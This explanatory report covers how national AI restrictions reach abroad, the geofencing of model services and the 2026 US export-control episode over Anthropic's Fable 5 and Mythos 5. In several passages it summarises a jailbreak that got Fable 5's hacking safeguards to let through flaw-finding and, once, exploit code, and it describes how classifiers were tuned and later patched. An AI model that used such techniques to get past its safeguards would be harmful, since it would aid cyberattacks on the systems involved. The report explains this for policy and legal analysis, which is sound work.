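# National AI restrictions beyond national borders, and the geofencing of AI models

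## What does it mean for an AI restriction to reach beyond a country's borders?

A state's rule has extraterritorial reach when it affects people, companies or conduct outside that state's territory. Competition law and economic sanctions have had this reach for decades. Restrictions on artificial intelligence now have it too, largely because companies run large AI models as a single online service for customers in many countries, and the data centre that runs the model may be in a different country from the customer.

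A country's AI restriction can reach abroad because the supplier is in that country or because the customer is. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two of its models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The European Union's AI Act can apply because of the customer. In an example from *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), the Act may cover a credit score that a company computes in Lagos if a European lender relies on it. Companies that face such rules often use geofencing, which means allowing, refusing or changing a service according to where a user is or which state's rules apply to that user.

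### Making a rule and enforcing it

Lawyers call a state's authority over people, things and events its jurisdiction. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make rules, and enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel obedience to them. Some works, such as *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020), count the power of courts to decide cases as a third kind. A state that makes a rule will normally want to enforce it (Ryngaert, *Jurisdiction*, 2019), but the powers to make and enforce rules have different geographic limits.

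The usual starting point is the *Lotus* case, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. The French steamer Lotus had hit a Turkish vessel on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals, and Turkey had put a French national on trial. The court held that no state may use its official power on another state's territory without a rule that permits it, and that remains the law. The court also gave states wide discretion to apply their own laws to events abroad, but states no longer accept quite that much freedom. Kamminga holds that a state needs a sufficient connection to the conduct it wants to regulate, as do van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, a group of European and Chinese jurists, in *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (2024).

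A US official may well have the authority to write a rule about who in Frankfurt can use an American model, but would need Germany's consent to enter a Frankfurt data centre and shut the model down.

The oldest connection that lets a state regulate something is territory. Under the Restatement (Fourth), an influential American summary of foreign relations law, a state may make law for persons, property and conduct within its territory (wording reproduced in *Chua Han Mow v. United States*, a page of H2O's open legal casebook). This is harder to apply online, where an act can begin in one country and finish in another. Van Benthem and colleagues see a growing emphasis on where the act has its result. A company can choose where it processes data, or spread the processing over several countries, so a regulator can hardly tell where it happened. For an AI service, that reasoning favours the place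 where the answer arrives over the location of the data centre.

A state can regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are on the basis of nationality, and few governments object. An American AI company, for example, remains subject to American law even if every server it uses is in Norway. Some states also claim authority over foreign subsidiaries that their nationals control, but not everyone accepts this.

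The loosest of the usual grounds, effects, allows a state to regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home. A US court relied on it in a 1945 antitrust case against the Aluminum Company of America, and the EU has since used it against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Nobody has settled how large the effect must be. Van Benthem and colleagues worry that nearly anything online can be argued to affect nearly anything else, and a widely used AI model is a good example. Governments that cite national security can also rely on the protective principle, which covers foreign threats to a state's vital interests. Kamminga accepts this principle as valid but considers its conditions ill-defined.

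These grounds overlap, and in Kamminga's account states pick whichever one supports the policy they already want. When several states have a claim, no customary rule ranks their claims. I therefore don't expect the law on rule-making to stop many AI restrictions, though the limits on enforcement are stricter.

A state that cannot send inspectors abroad can enforce its rules through what a company has inside its territory. Prosecutors can charge the company's employees, and courts can seize its property. If it has neither there, the government can still shut it out of the market. Van Benthem and colleagues describe police obtaining electronic evidence in a similar way, by leaving the foreign server alone and going through an intermediary on their own soil that controls the data. An order to a model developer works the same way, since engineers in California can cut off a user in Kenya without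 any official crossing a border. If a company has no staff, assets or sales worth keeping in the country, the state can do little to enforce its rule.

Other governments can also oppose such restrictions. In 1982 the United States forbade non-US firms to export certain oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and in 1996 Congress passed a law to penalise foreign firms that dealt in property Cuba had expropriated. According to Kamminga, Washington eventually suspended enforcement after diplomatic protests and after the affected states adopted blocking statutes, laws that forbid companies to comply with the foreign rule.

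### The parts of a model service

What a state can get hold of depends on who does what in the service, and one company rarely does everything.

The central part of an AI model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in a large file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, mostly keep their weights secret, while developers of open-weight models let anyone download them. A hosted model's weights are on servers in a data centre, where specialised chips run the model on each request, a process called inference. Customers use the model through an API, a connection that lets a program send requests and receive answers without access to the weights.

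Many customers buy access to a model from a cloud company that resells it, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, and never deal with the developer. The model may then be built into an application, such as a bank's customer chatbot, before it reaches the end user. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 model providers and used over 13,000 public documents to identify relationships among about 9,700 organisations. It describes these relationships as a network because a firm can be the supplier in one deal and the customer in another.

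The parties in an AI supply chain often don't know what the others are doing. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the example of a customer service chatbot in which one organisation provides the model, another hosts it, a client developer adds safeguards and company knowledge, and the user personalises it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that end users in particular see little of what happens upstream. For border controls, it probably matters more that developers can't see end users. A developer that sells through a reseller to an application maker may not know who is using its model, and has to apply any restriction through those intermediaries. When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June 2026, it had to ask AWS to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported.

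### Where a border can go

A state or a company can draw the line at five places in such a service.

1. Where the weights are. A state can keep the file at home, or require a licence before it leaves (an export control). Beijing has a plan of roughly this kind, according to CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026): foreign customers could go on using Chinese AI through clouds and websites, while the technology itself would face export restrictions. The line does nothing for a model whose weights are already public.
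2. Where the computing happens. Customers often ask for this themselves, because of privacy rules. AWS's *Regional availability by models* offers processing in one cloud region, within one geography such as the EU or Japan, or anywhere. Anthropic's *Data residency* page offers the United States or the whole world, charges 1.1 times the standard rate for the US option on its newer models, and treats storage as a separate setting. A connected service such as Slack may still process data abroad, Anthropic warns. And none of these settings decides who may send a request.
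3. Where the user is. Companies publish supported-country lists and refuse requests that seem to come from elsewhere.
4. Who the user is. The June 2026 order went by nationality, and so covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Ownership is the corporate equivalent. Under Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the company refuses any firm that companies headquartered in an unsupported region own by more than 50 per cent, directly or indirectly, wherever that firm operates.
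5. What the answer contains. The service stays open everywhere and some answers change by place. Search engines went through this earlier. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that the European "right to be forgotten", under which people can have certain search results about themselves removed, did not oblige search engines to remove them outside the Union.

Restrictions further down this list require the company to know more about other people. The company knows where its own weights and servers are, and it can estimate a user's location from the network connection. Nationality takes an identity check, and ownership may take a search through several layers of holding companies. Controlling content requires inspecting the model's answers.

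### Outward, inward and self-imposed limits

Some restrictions limit the export of models, as the June order did, and China has considered its own. In July 2026 AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported, citing three people familiar with the meetings, that Chinese authorities had met leading technology firms to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai as the firms involved, and adds that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights. The plan CNews described in October looks narrower than the one discussed in July, since it would still allow access through clouds and websites.

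Restrictions on models coming into a country have a firmer legal basis, because the state is regulating conduct at home. In October 2026 the US administration barred federal civilian agencies from buying or using the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. China's ministries protested against discrimination and the stretching of "national security", as quoted in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*. They did not deny that Washington may decide what its own agencies buy. The EU's AI Act is also a restriction of this kind, since it sets conditions for selling into the EU that a foreign developer must meet or stay out.

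Companies also set limits themselves. Anthropic's ownership rule is one, although the company cites legal and regulatory risk among its reasons, so the choice is not entirely independent of governments. Customers set them too, as Alibaba did when it barred its employees from using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, from 10 July 2026. A company can lift its own limit at any time, but a customer it shuts out has no government licence to apply for.

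### One request, several states

Large employers now buy AI services for staff in dozens of countries. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian firm, is to provide Anthropic's Claude models to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a Brazilian engineer in the Frankfurt office of an Indian multinational asks the in-house assistant to assess a loan file for a client, a bank in Paris. The assistant, built by a British software firm, passes the request to an American cloud company that resells an American developer's model. The cloud company has been told it can run the model anywhere, and it does so in Tokyo.

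| Point in the service | State with a claim | Ground | What that state can act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, property of the US developer | United States | Nationality of the developer | The developer's staff, offices and money |
| Computing in Tokyo | Japan | Territory | The building and the people who run it |
| Cloud company | United States | Nationality of the operator | The operator's headquarters |
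| Application | United Kingdom | Territory and nationality | The software firm |
| User's location, Frankfurt | Germany and the EU | Territory | The local office, and the developer's European sales |
| User's nationality | Brazil | Nationality | Very little while the engineer stays abroad |
| User's employer | India | Nationality | The parent company |
| Answer, which the Paris bank uses | France and the EU | Territory or effects | The bank |

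The Tokyo rows are realistic. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that US companies operated 48 per cent of them by investment value. The figure is rough because the study used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity and could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of the projects. The paper also stresses that a legal claim over a data centre is not the same as control of it, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements.

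Suppose the United States now bars foreign nationals from the model. The engineer loses access, although nobody in the exchange is in the United States. The rule picks out users by nationality, but its legal basis is that the developer is American. The nationality ground would not cover the engineer, who is Brazilian, because it applies only to a state's own people. Moving the computing from Tokyo to Frankfurt would replace Japan's claim with a German one but would not change the American claim. As a foreign national, the engineer would still be barred after a transfer to the New York office.

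If the loan assessment falls under the AI Act, the EU can set conditions for both the bank and the developer. The developer could leave the EU market if it gave up its European customers, but the bank could not easily leave. A change of shareholders could also end access before any government acts. If a Chinese company bought 51 per cent of the multinational, a developer with an ownership rule like Anthropic's would refuse requests from Frankfurt and all the firm's other offices.

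## What happened when the United States barred foreign nationals from two AI models in June 2026?

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, in any country, used its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

### One model, two products

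Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic had first shown a Mythos model in April, and thought it too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to sell to the public. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that would use it to repair their own systems. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme began with 12 American firms and took in about 40 more, and that the administration then approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 others. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale.

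Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like hacking. As a safety margin, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that got past them would probably reach something harmless.

### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

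Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also resells its models. In the days after the launch, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking skills of every leading model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

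According to an Anthropic source, the government told the company at 1 pm on Friday to take both models down within 90 minutes, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Anthropic left them up. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to the models.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a particular kind of transaction. According to a Bloomberg report quoted by News Times (2026), Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, "including deemed export". In US law, a deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which counts as an export to that person's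 country, so the rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule did not cover lawful US residents, although some early reports said access was limited to US citizens.

Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for any breach. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), lawyers dispute whether using a model over the internet is an export, and a customer with employees in Canada had sued by the end of the month.

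### Why Americans lost access too

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. This explanation is sound. Blocking foreign network addresses would have missed a Canadian in Seattle, whom the order covered, and cut off an American in Paris, whom it did not. Payment cards and addresses point to a country, often the wrong one, and neither proves nationality.

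Business customers made it harder to block only foreign nationals, because Anthropic often knows the employer's account but not the person typing. It could perhaps have kept serving a few American firms by hand that night, but nearly any large firm employs some foreign nationals, each of whom would have needed a licence. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, adds that many customers share the same cloud service, which made a selective block impractical and a global shutdown the easiest course.

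Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, to what Anthropic called hundreds of millions of people. The order cut off every foreign user, and American users lost access too because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart.

### What the record supports

Bloomberg and Reuters saw copies of the letter, Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, answered questions about it in a House committee in July. Its date, scope, legal grounds and penalties are not in doubt, but accounts of the phone calls on 11 and 12 June come mostly from unnamed people on one side or the other.

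Lutnick's letter gave the risk of diversion as the reason. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald). Officials also accused Anthropic of ignoring a weakness in its safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that the administration had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the jailbreak, and that Amodei had said it was not a serious risk and refused to fix it (Albergotti 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

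A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and that the company never refused a fix (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic did refuse to withdraw the models, since it kept them up past the deadline and argued that evening that a narrow jailbreak was no reason for a recall. The two sides dispute whether it also refused to fix them. Sacks gave his version under his own name, but he was not neutral, as he had accused Anthropic the previous October of using fear to shape regulation in its favour.

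On 12 June, Anthropic described the jailbreak as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. On 30 June, it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

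If those tests are right, this jailbreak gave a foreign intelligence service nothing it couldn't already get, including from a Chinese model. Anthropic ran the tests itself, so they warrant some caution. But Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

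The government's worry goes beyond what Amazon's researchers got out of the model. The two products share one model, so only the safeguards keep Fable 5's public users from Mythos-level hacking skills, and a small hole in them may be a sign of bigger ones. Anthropic answers that the technique got only as far as its safety margin, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of harmful behaviour. It had also never promised perfect safeguards, which it thinks no developer can build today.

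An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This weakens Anthropic's argument that the same standard would halt all new frontier releases, but only until its rivals reached that level, as they were bound to do. Anthropic's own marketing had also helped the government's case. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), argued that a company that kept describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually.

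The evidence that China had already gained access is thin. One person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos, but how and when is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it in the talks. The claim that the government approved Fable 5 before its release is no better supported. It comes from a person close to Anthropic who spoke to Reuters, while Axios's source on the same side said only that officials had been notified and did not object.

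Anthropic's complaint about the process is better supported. It wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a statutory procedure that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler told the committee other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He would not confirm Jassy's role. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the department's own evaluation of the risks, which he said was the job of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The letter did not explain the danger in technical terms, so Anthropic had to work out what it was supposed to fix.

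### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers went to Washington that weekend, but the first round of talks ended without agreement. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only, and only for the organisations on a list attached to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the right to change the list at any time. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

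Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, while Fable 5, which was built for the public, stayed off. That order is understandable because Mythos 5 had a short list of known customers, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The exemption also made access depend on a user's employer instead of their nationality. A French engineer at a listed American utility could now use Mythos 5, but an American engineer at an unlisted one still could not, because Anthropic reopened it only to the approved group.

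On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

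Anthropic's own list of promises is longer and more specific. It will give government testers expanded early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. It has also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier raises more false alarms during routine coding, so the settlement also inconveniences ordinary users.

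Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services. Customers who bought it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had to wait until Anthropic could restore it there, with no date given.

Anthropic did not restore Mythos 5 to all its earlier users at once. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing in early June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). On 30 June Anthropic said it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government over the other American and foreign partners. No foreign partner needed a licence by then, so the government evidently kept a say over who got the model after it had dropped the legal requirement.

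### A request in place of an order

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which took a quite different approach to powerful models. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the NSA's director would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to pick those partners together with officials. Some press accounts describe this as 30 days before public release, but the order refers to release to trusted partners.

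Officials most often cite section 3(c) of the executive order, which provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new AI models. This limits what agencies can do under the order, but it doesn't remove their existing powers, and section 5 expressly preserves the authority that other laws give them. Lutnick relied on export law, so the government could promise developers a voluntary system on 2 June and send one of them a compulsory licence requirement on 12 June without formally contradicting itself.

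OpenAI was the next company to release a model, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science policy, asked it to limit the launch to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which companies were taking part, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each one. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to clear its customers one by one, and it said publicly that this process should not become the long-term default.

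CAISI then ran more tests, with OpenAI's engineers in Washington to answer questions, and the public launch followed on 9 July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during the talks, Fortune (2026) reported, without giving details. When the press described the launch as approved, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

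| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Licence requirement with criminal and civil penalties | Request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who was shut out | In law, foreign nationals; in practice everyone | Everyone outside about 20 companies |
| Broad access began or resumed | 1 July | 9 July |
| What a customer could challenge in court | The letter | No order existed |

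The two cases had much the same effect on users in Nairobi or Lyon, who could use neither model. The request was easier on OpenAI, which lost no product that customers already relied on and faced no penalties, but it was harder to contest. The customer with staff in Canada had a government order to challenge in court, while a company outside OpenAI's 20 had nothing comparable.

OpenAI was free to say no, but how voluntary the request was is open to question, because it came two weeks after the shutdown at Anthropic, which had said no. The commentator Okhodjaev, drawing on press reports, writes that Lutnick phoned Altman to warn against launching without the agreement of agencies beyond Commerce. In July, a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies had now seen that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread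 if they skip the voluntary route.

### Later models

The administration finished the voluntary framework on time at the start of August and briefed companies on it, but did not publish it. Semafor noted that uninvited firms would have to decide whether to join without having seen its terms. By September a coalition from the left and the right was asking for the text, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still unpublished on 10 September.

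In October the White House and several leading companies issued a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which was also voluntary. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a step towards industry self-regulation, though one that left important questions unanswered.

As of early December 2026, Commerce has not publicly imposed a similar licence requirement on any later model. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, is on general sale, including through the three big American clouds, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. This is only moderately reassuring, because "is informed" letters are private. The public heard about the June letter within hours because it took a product away from people already using it. A company that received one before a launch could delay the model, and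 its customers abroad might never learn why.

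## Is using a model from abroad an export?

Using a model from abroad is probably not an export under the rules as US officials applied them before June 2026. For years the Commerce Department had told companies that letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export, as long as the foreigner never received the software itself. Howard Lutnick took the opposite view of AI models when he wrote to Anthropic. No court has decided whether he was right, because he lifted the controls before a judge could rule.

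The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, cover goods, software and technology. American items stay subject to the EAR wherever in the world they go. However, an item needs a licence only if a more specific rule requires one, usually because the item is on a public list of controlled products, or because of who will use it and for what.

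### The definitions

Most of the definitions that matter are in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

- An export is an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States "in any manner". Emailing a file to Toronto is an export, and so is carrying it there on a laptop.
- A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares technology or source code with a foreign person in speech or writing.
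- A deemed export, a release to a foreign person inside the United States, counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. It covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, the version that a computer runs.
- A foreign person is anyone except a US citizen, a permanent resident or a "protected individual", a status that covers refugees, for example. Companies incorporated abroad are foreign persons too.

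In the EAR, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, which is narrower than its ordinary meaning. A poem is not technology, so the EAR don't apply to it. They don't apply to published information either. The definition does include the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to 1996 or earlier, when nobody had AI models in mind.

An American engineer who shows unpublished chip designs to a Canadian colleague in Seattle makes a deemed export to Canada, unless the colleague has a green card.

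### Controls by private letter

BIS normally controls a product by publishing a rule. An "is informed" letter, the kind that Lutnick sent, is quicker because it binds the company that receives it immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public restrictions. Speed makes sense for chips because a published proposal would give the customer months to stock up.

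BIS can use such a letter to require a licence only for something that is already an export, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a foreign country. If a chat with Fable 5 was none of these, Anthropic needed no licence for it, however dangerous the model was. So the legal question is what a foreign user of Fable 5 received.

### The weights

A model's weights fit the definitions best, because sending the file to a customer abroad is a transmission out of the United States. Rozenshtein (2026), a Minnesota law professor, calls the weights "the actual technology item itself" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Harvard Law Review, giving a foreigner access to them is probably a release.

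It is unclear whether sharing model weights with a foreign colleague in the United States is a deemed export. Sharing object code with that colleague is not, and weights resemble object code in that people can't read them and they exist only for a computer to run. BIS avoided this problem in 2025 by listing weights as technology instead of software, but it has since deleted the listing.

A control on weights would also have done little about the danger that officials described in June. It would not have affected ordinary users, because Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. It would instead have restricted Anthropic's foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein points out that this might have shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

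### A single answer

When a model on an American server answers a user in Toronto, the text of the answer crosses the border. The EAR covers that text only if it is technology or software, so a poem would not count. Unpublished instructions for building a hacking tool probably qualify, and Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers answers of that kind.

The argument for treating a model's answers as exports is stronger than most commentary on the June order suggests. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 for a program, Anthropic sends source code out of the United States, which is an export under the plain wording of the rule. This usually goes unnoticed because ordinary source code needs no licence. But BIS can send an "is informed" letter about any item subject to the EAR, even one that normally needs no licence, so in principle it could have required a licence for exploit code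 that Fable 5 wrote for foreigners.

In his letter, Lutnick instead put the licence requirement on the two models by name. According to Mayer Brown, he also did not identify any product that the models are needed to develop, produce or use, although "technology" has to be information about some product.

Even a letter covering the model's answers would not easily justify shutting out every foreign user. Most answers are harmless, and some that sound dangerous only repeat public information, as Anthropic said of the flaws that Amazon's researchers had found. To block all foreign use, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest, a point on which the two sides disagreed. Harvard Law Review adds that a future answer doesn't exist yet, and that BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

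### A chat session

A chat user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. Online accounting software works the same way, and BIS has had a settled position on such services. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a January 2009 opinion that selling computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that opinion in 2014. BIS also took the view that a company doesn't export software by hosting it on a US server for foreigners to use, as long as they can't download it and don't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

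Companies across the cloud industry have relied on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June 2026. An agency can change its position, but it normally has to explain why. The House of Representatives voted in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, but this is only limited evidence that BIS didn't already have that power. Legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt, and a vote in one chamber in 2026 is a poor guide to what Congress meant in 2018.

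Unlike accounting software, which rearranges figures that the customer typed in, a frontier model can supply know-how that the customer never had. Using one is closer to phoning an expert. An American expert who explains unpublished controlled technology to a foreigner by phone is making a release under the definition, even without handing over a document. But only the technical explanation is a release, and the rest of the call is not an export. If the comparison holds for a model, it supports requiring a licence for certain answers but not for the session as a whole.

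### The provisions that Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on one regulation and one statute. The regulation, section 744.22 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, dates from BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). BIS says it may require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other states such as Iran and North Korea. It may also require one when there is such a risk of a "military-intelligence end use", such as building, operating or repairing certain listed military items for those services.

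The obvious objection is that Lutnick applied a rule about a few named countries to every foreign person in the world. Commerce can reasonably answer that an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, would sign up for Fable 5 through an account in a third country, which a block on Russia alone would miss. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives the finding of risk some factual basis, given the model's reported hacking skills.

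But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide licence for almost any useful product, since almost anything can reach Moscow through a third country. It's hard to see what "specific" would then exclude. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented. BIS also reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so an innocent customer who applied, such as a Canadian programmer, would probably have been refused.

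Harvard Law Review also complains that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence end uses the models enabled. This complaint is less damaging. Although finding a bug in a hospital's software is not obviously the operation or repair of a military item, Commerce doesn't have to show a forbidden use if it can show a risk that a forbidden user will get the product.

The statute, section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, sets up a process for several departments to jointly identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, whether controlling it would slow American development, and whether a control would stop it from spreading. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment. The Commerce Secretary then controls the identified technologies, if necessary through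 interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

Congress was clearly describing letters like Lutnick's in that last phrase. But the power covers only technology that the departments have already identified, and Fable 5 was three days old. Four House members, two from each party, raised this problem in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, on what basis it had skipped it. Commerce might answer that the departments had already identified a wider class that includes the models.

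Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, did not give that answer when he defended the lack of an interagency review in July. He compared such letters with licence applications, S&P Global reported, but reviewing an application is a different step from identifying a technology in the first place.

Under the same statute, the Secretary must consider which countries the United States already restricts and who is likely to use the technology. Lutnick imposed the same requirement on Canada and China, which is hard to reconcile with that duty.

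### The best case for Commerce

Commerce's strongest argument is based on what Mythos 5 can do. A person has to possess most dangerous goods to use them, so it made sense to write export law around shipments and transfers. But a hostile intelligence officer doesn't need a hacking model's weights if a session with the model will find the flaw and write the exploit. Mayer Brown offers a narrow reading of the order along these lines, in which BIS was trying to control the models' offensive output and was not claiming power over AI models in general.

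The harm a foreigner could do with an American service is a good reason for Congress to give BIS power over sessions. It is a much less convincing reason to read that power into the existing rules, because their definitions depend on what someone transmitted or revealed, not on the potential harm.

Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to base another argument on distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. A laboratory that sends enough questions can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. Commerce could argue that if enough sessions can transfer the technology abroad, each session is a small release of it.

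The essay replies that people can also work out a program's source code from its object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the EAR don't treat giving someone object code as a deemed export. This is a good answer for a Canadian in Seattle, but it doesn't help a Canadian in Toronto, because the exclusion for object code applies only inside the United States. Sending a program abroad is an export in any form. For the user in Toronto, Anthropic's better defence is that it sends no part of the model.

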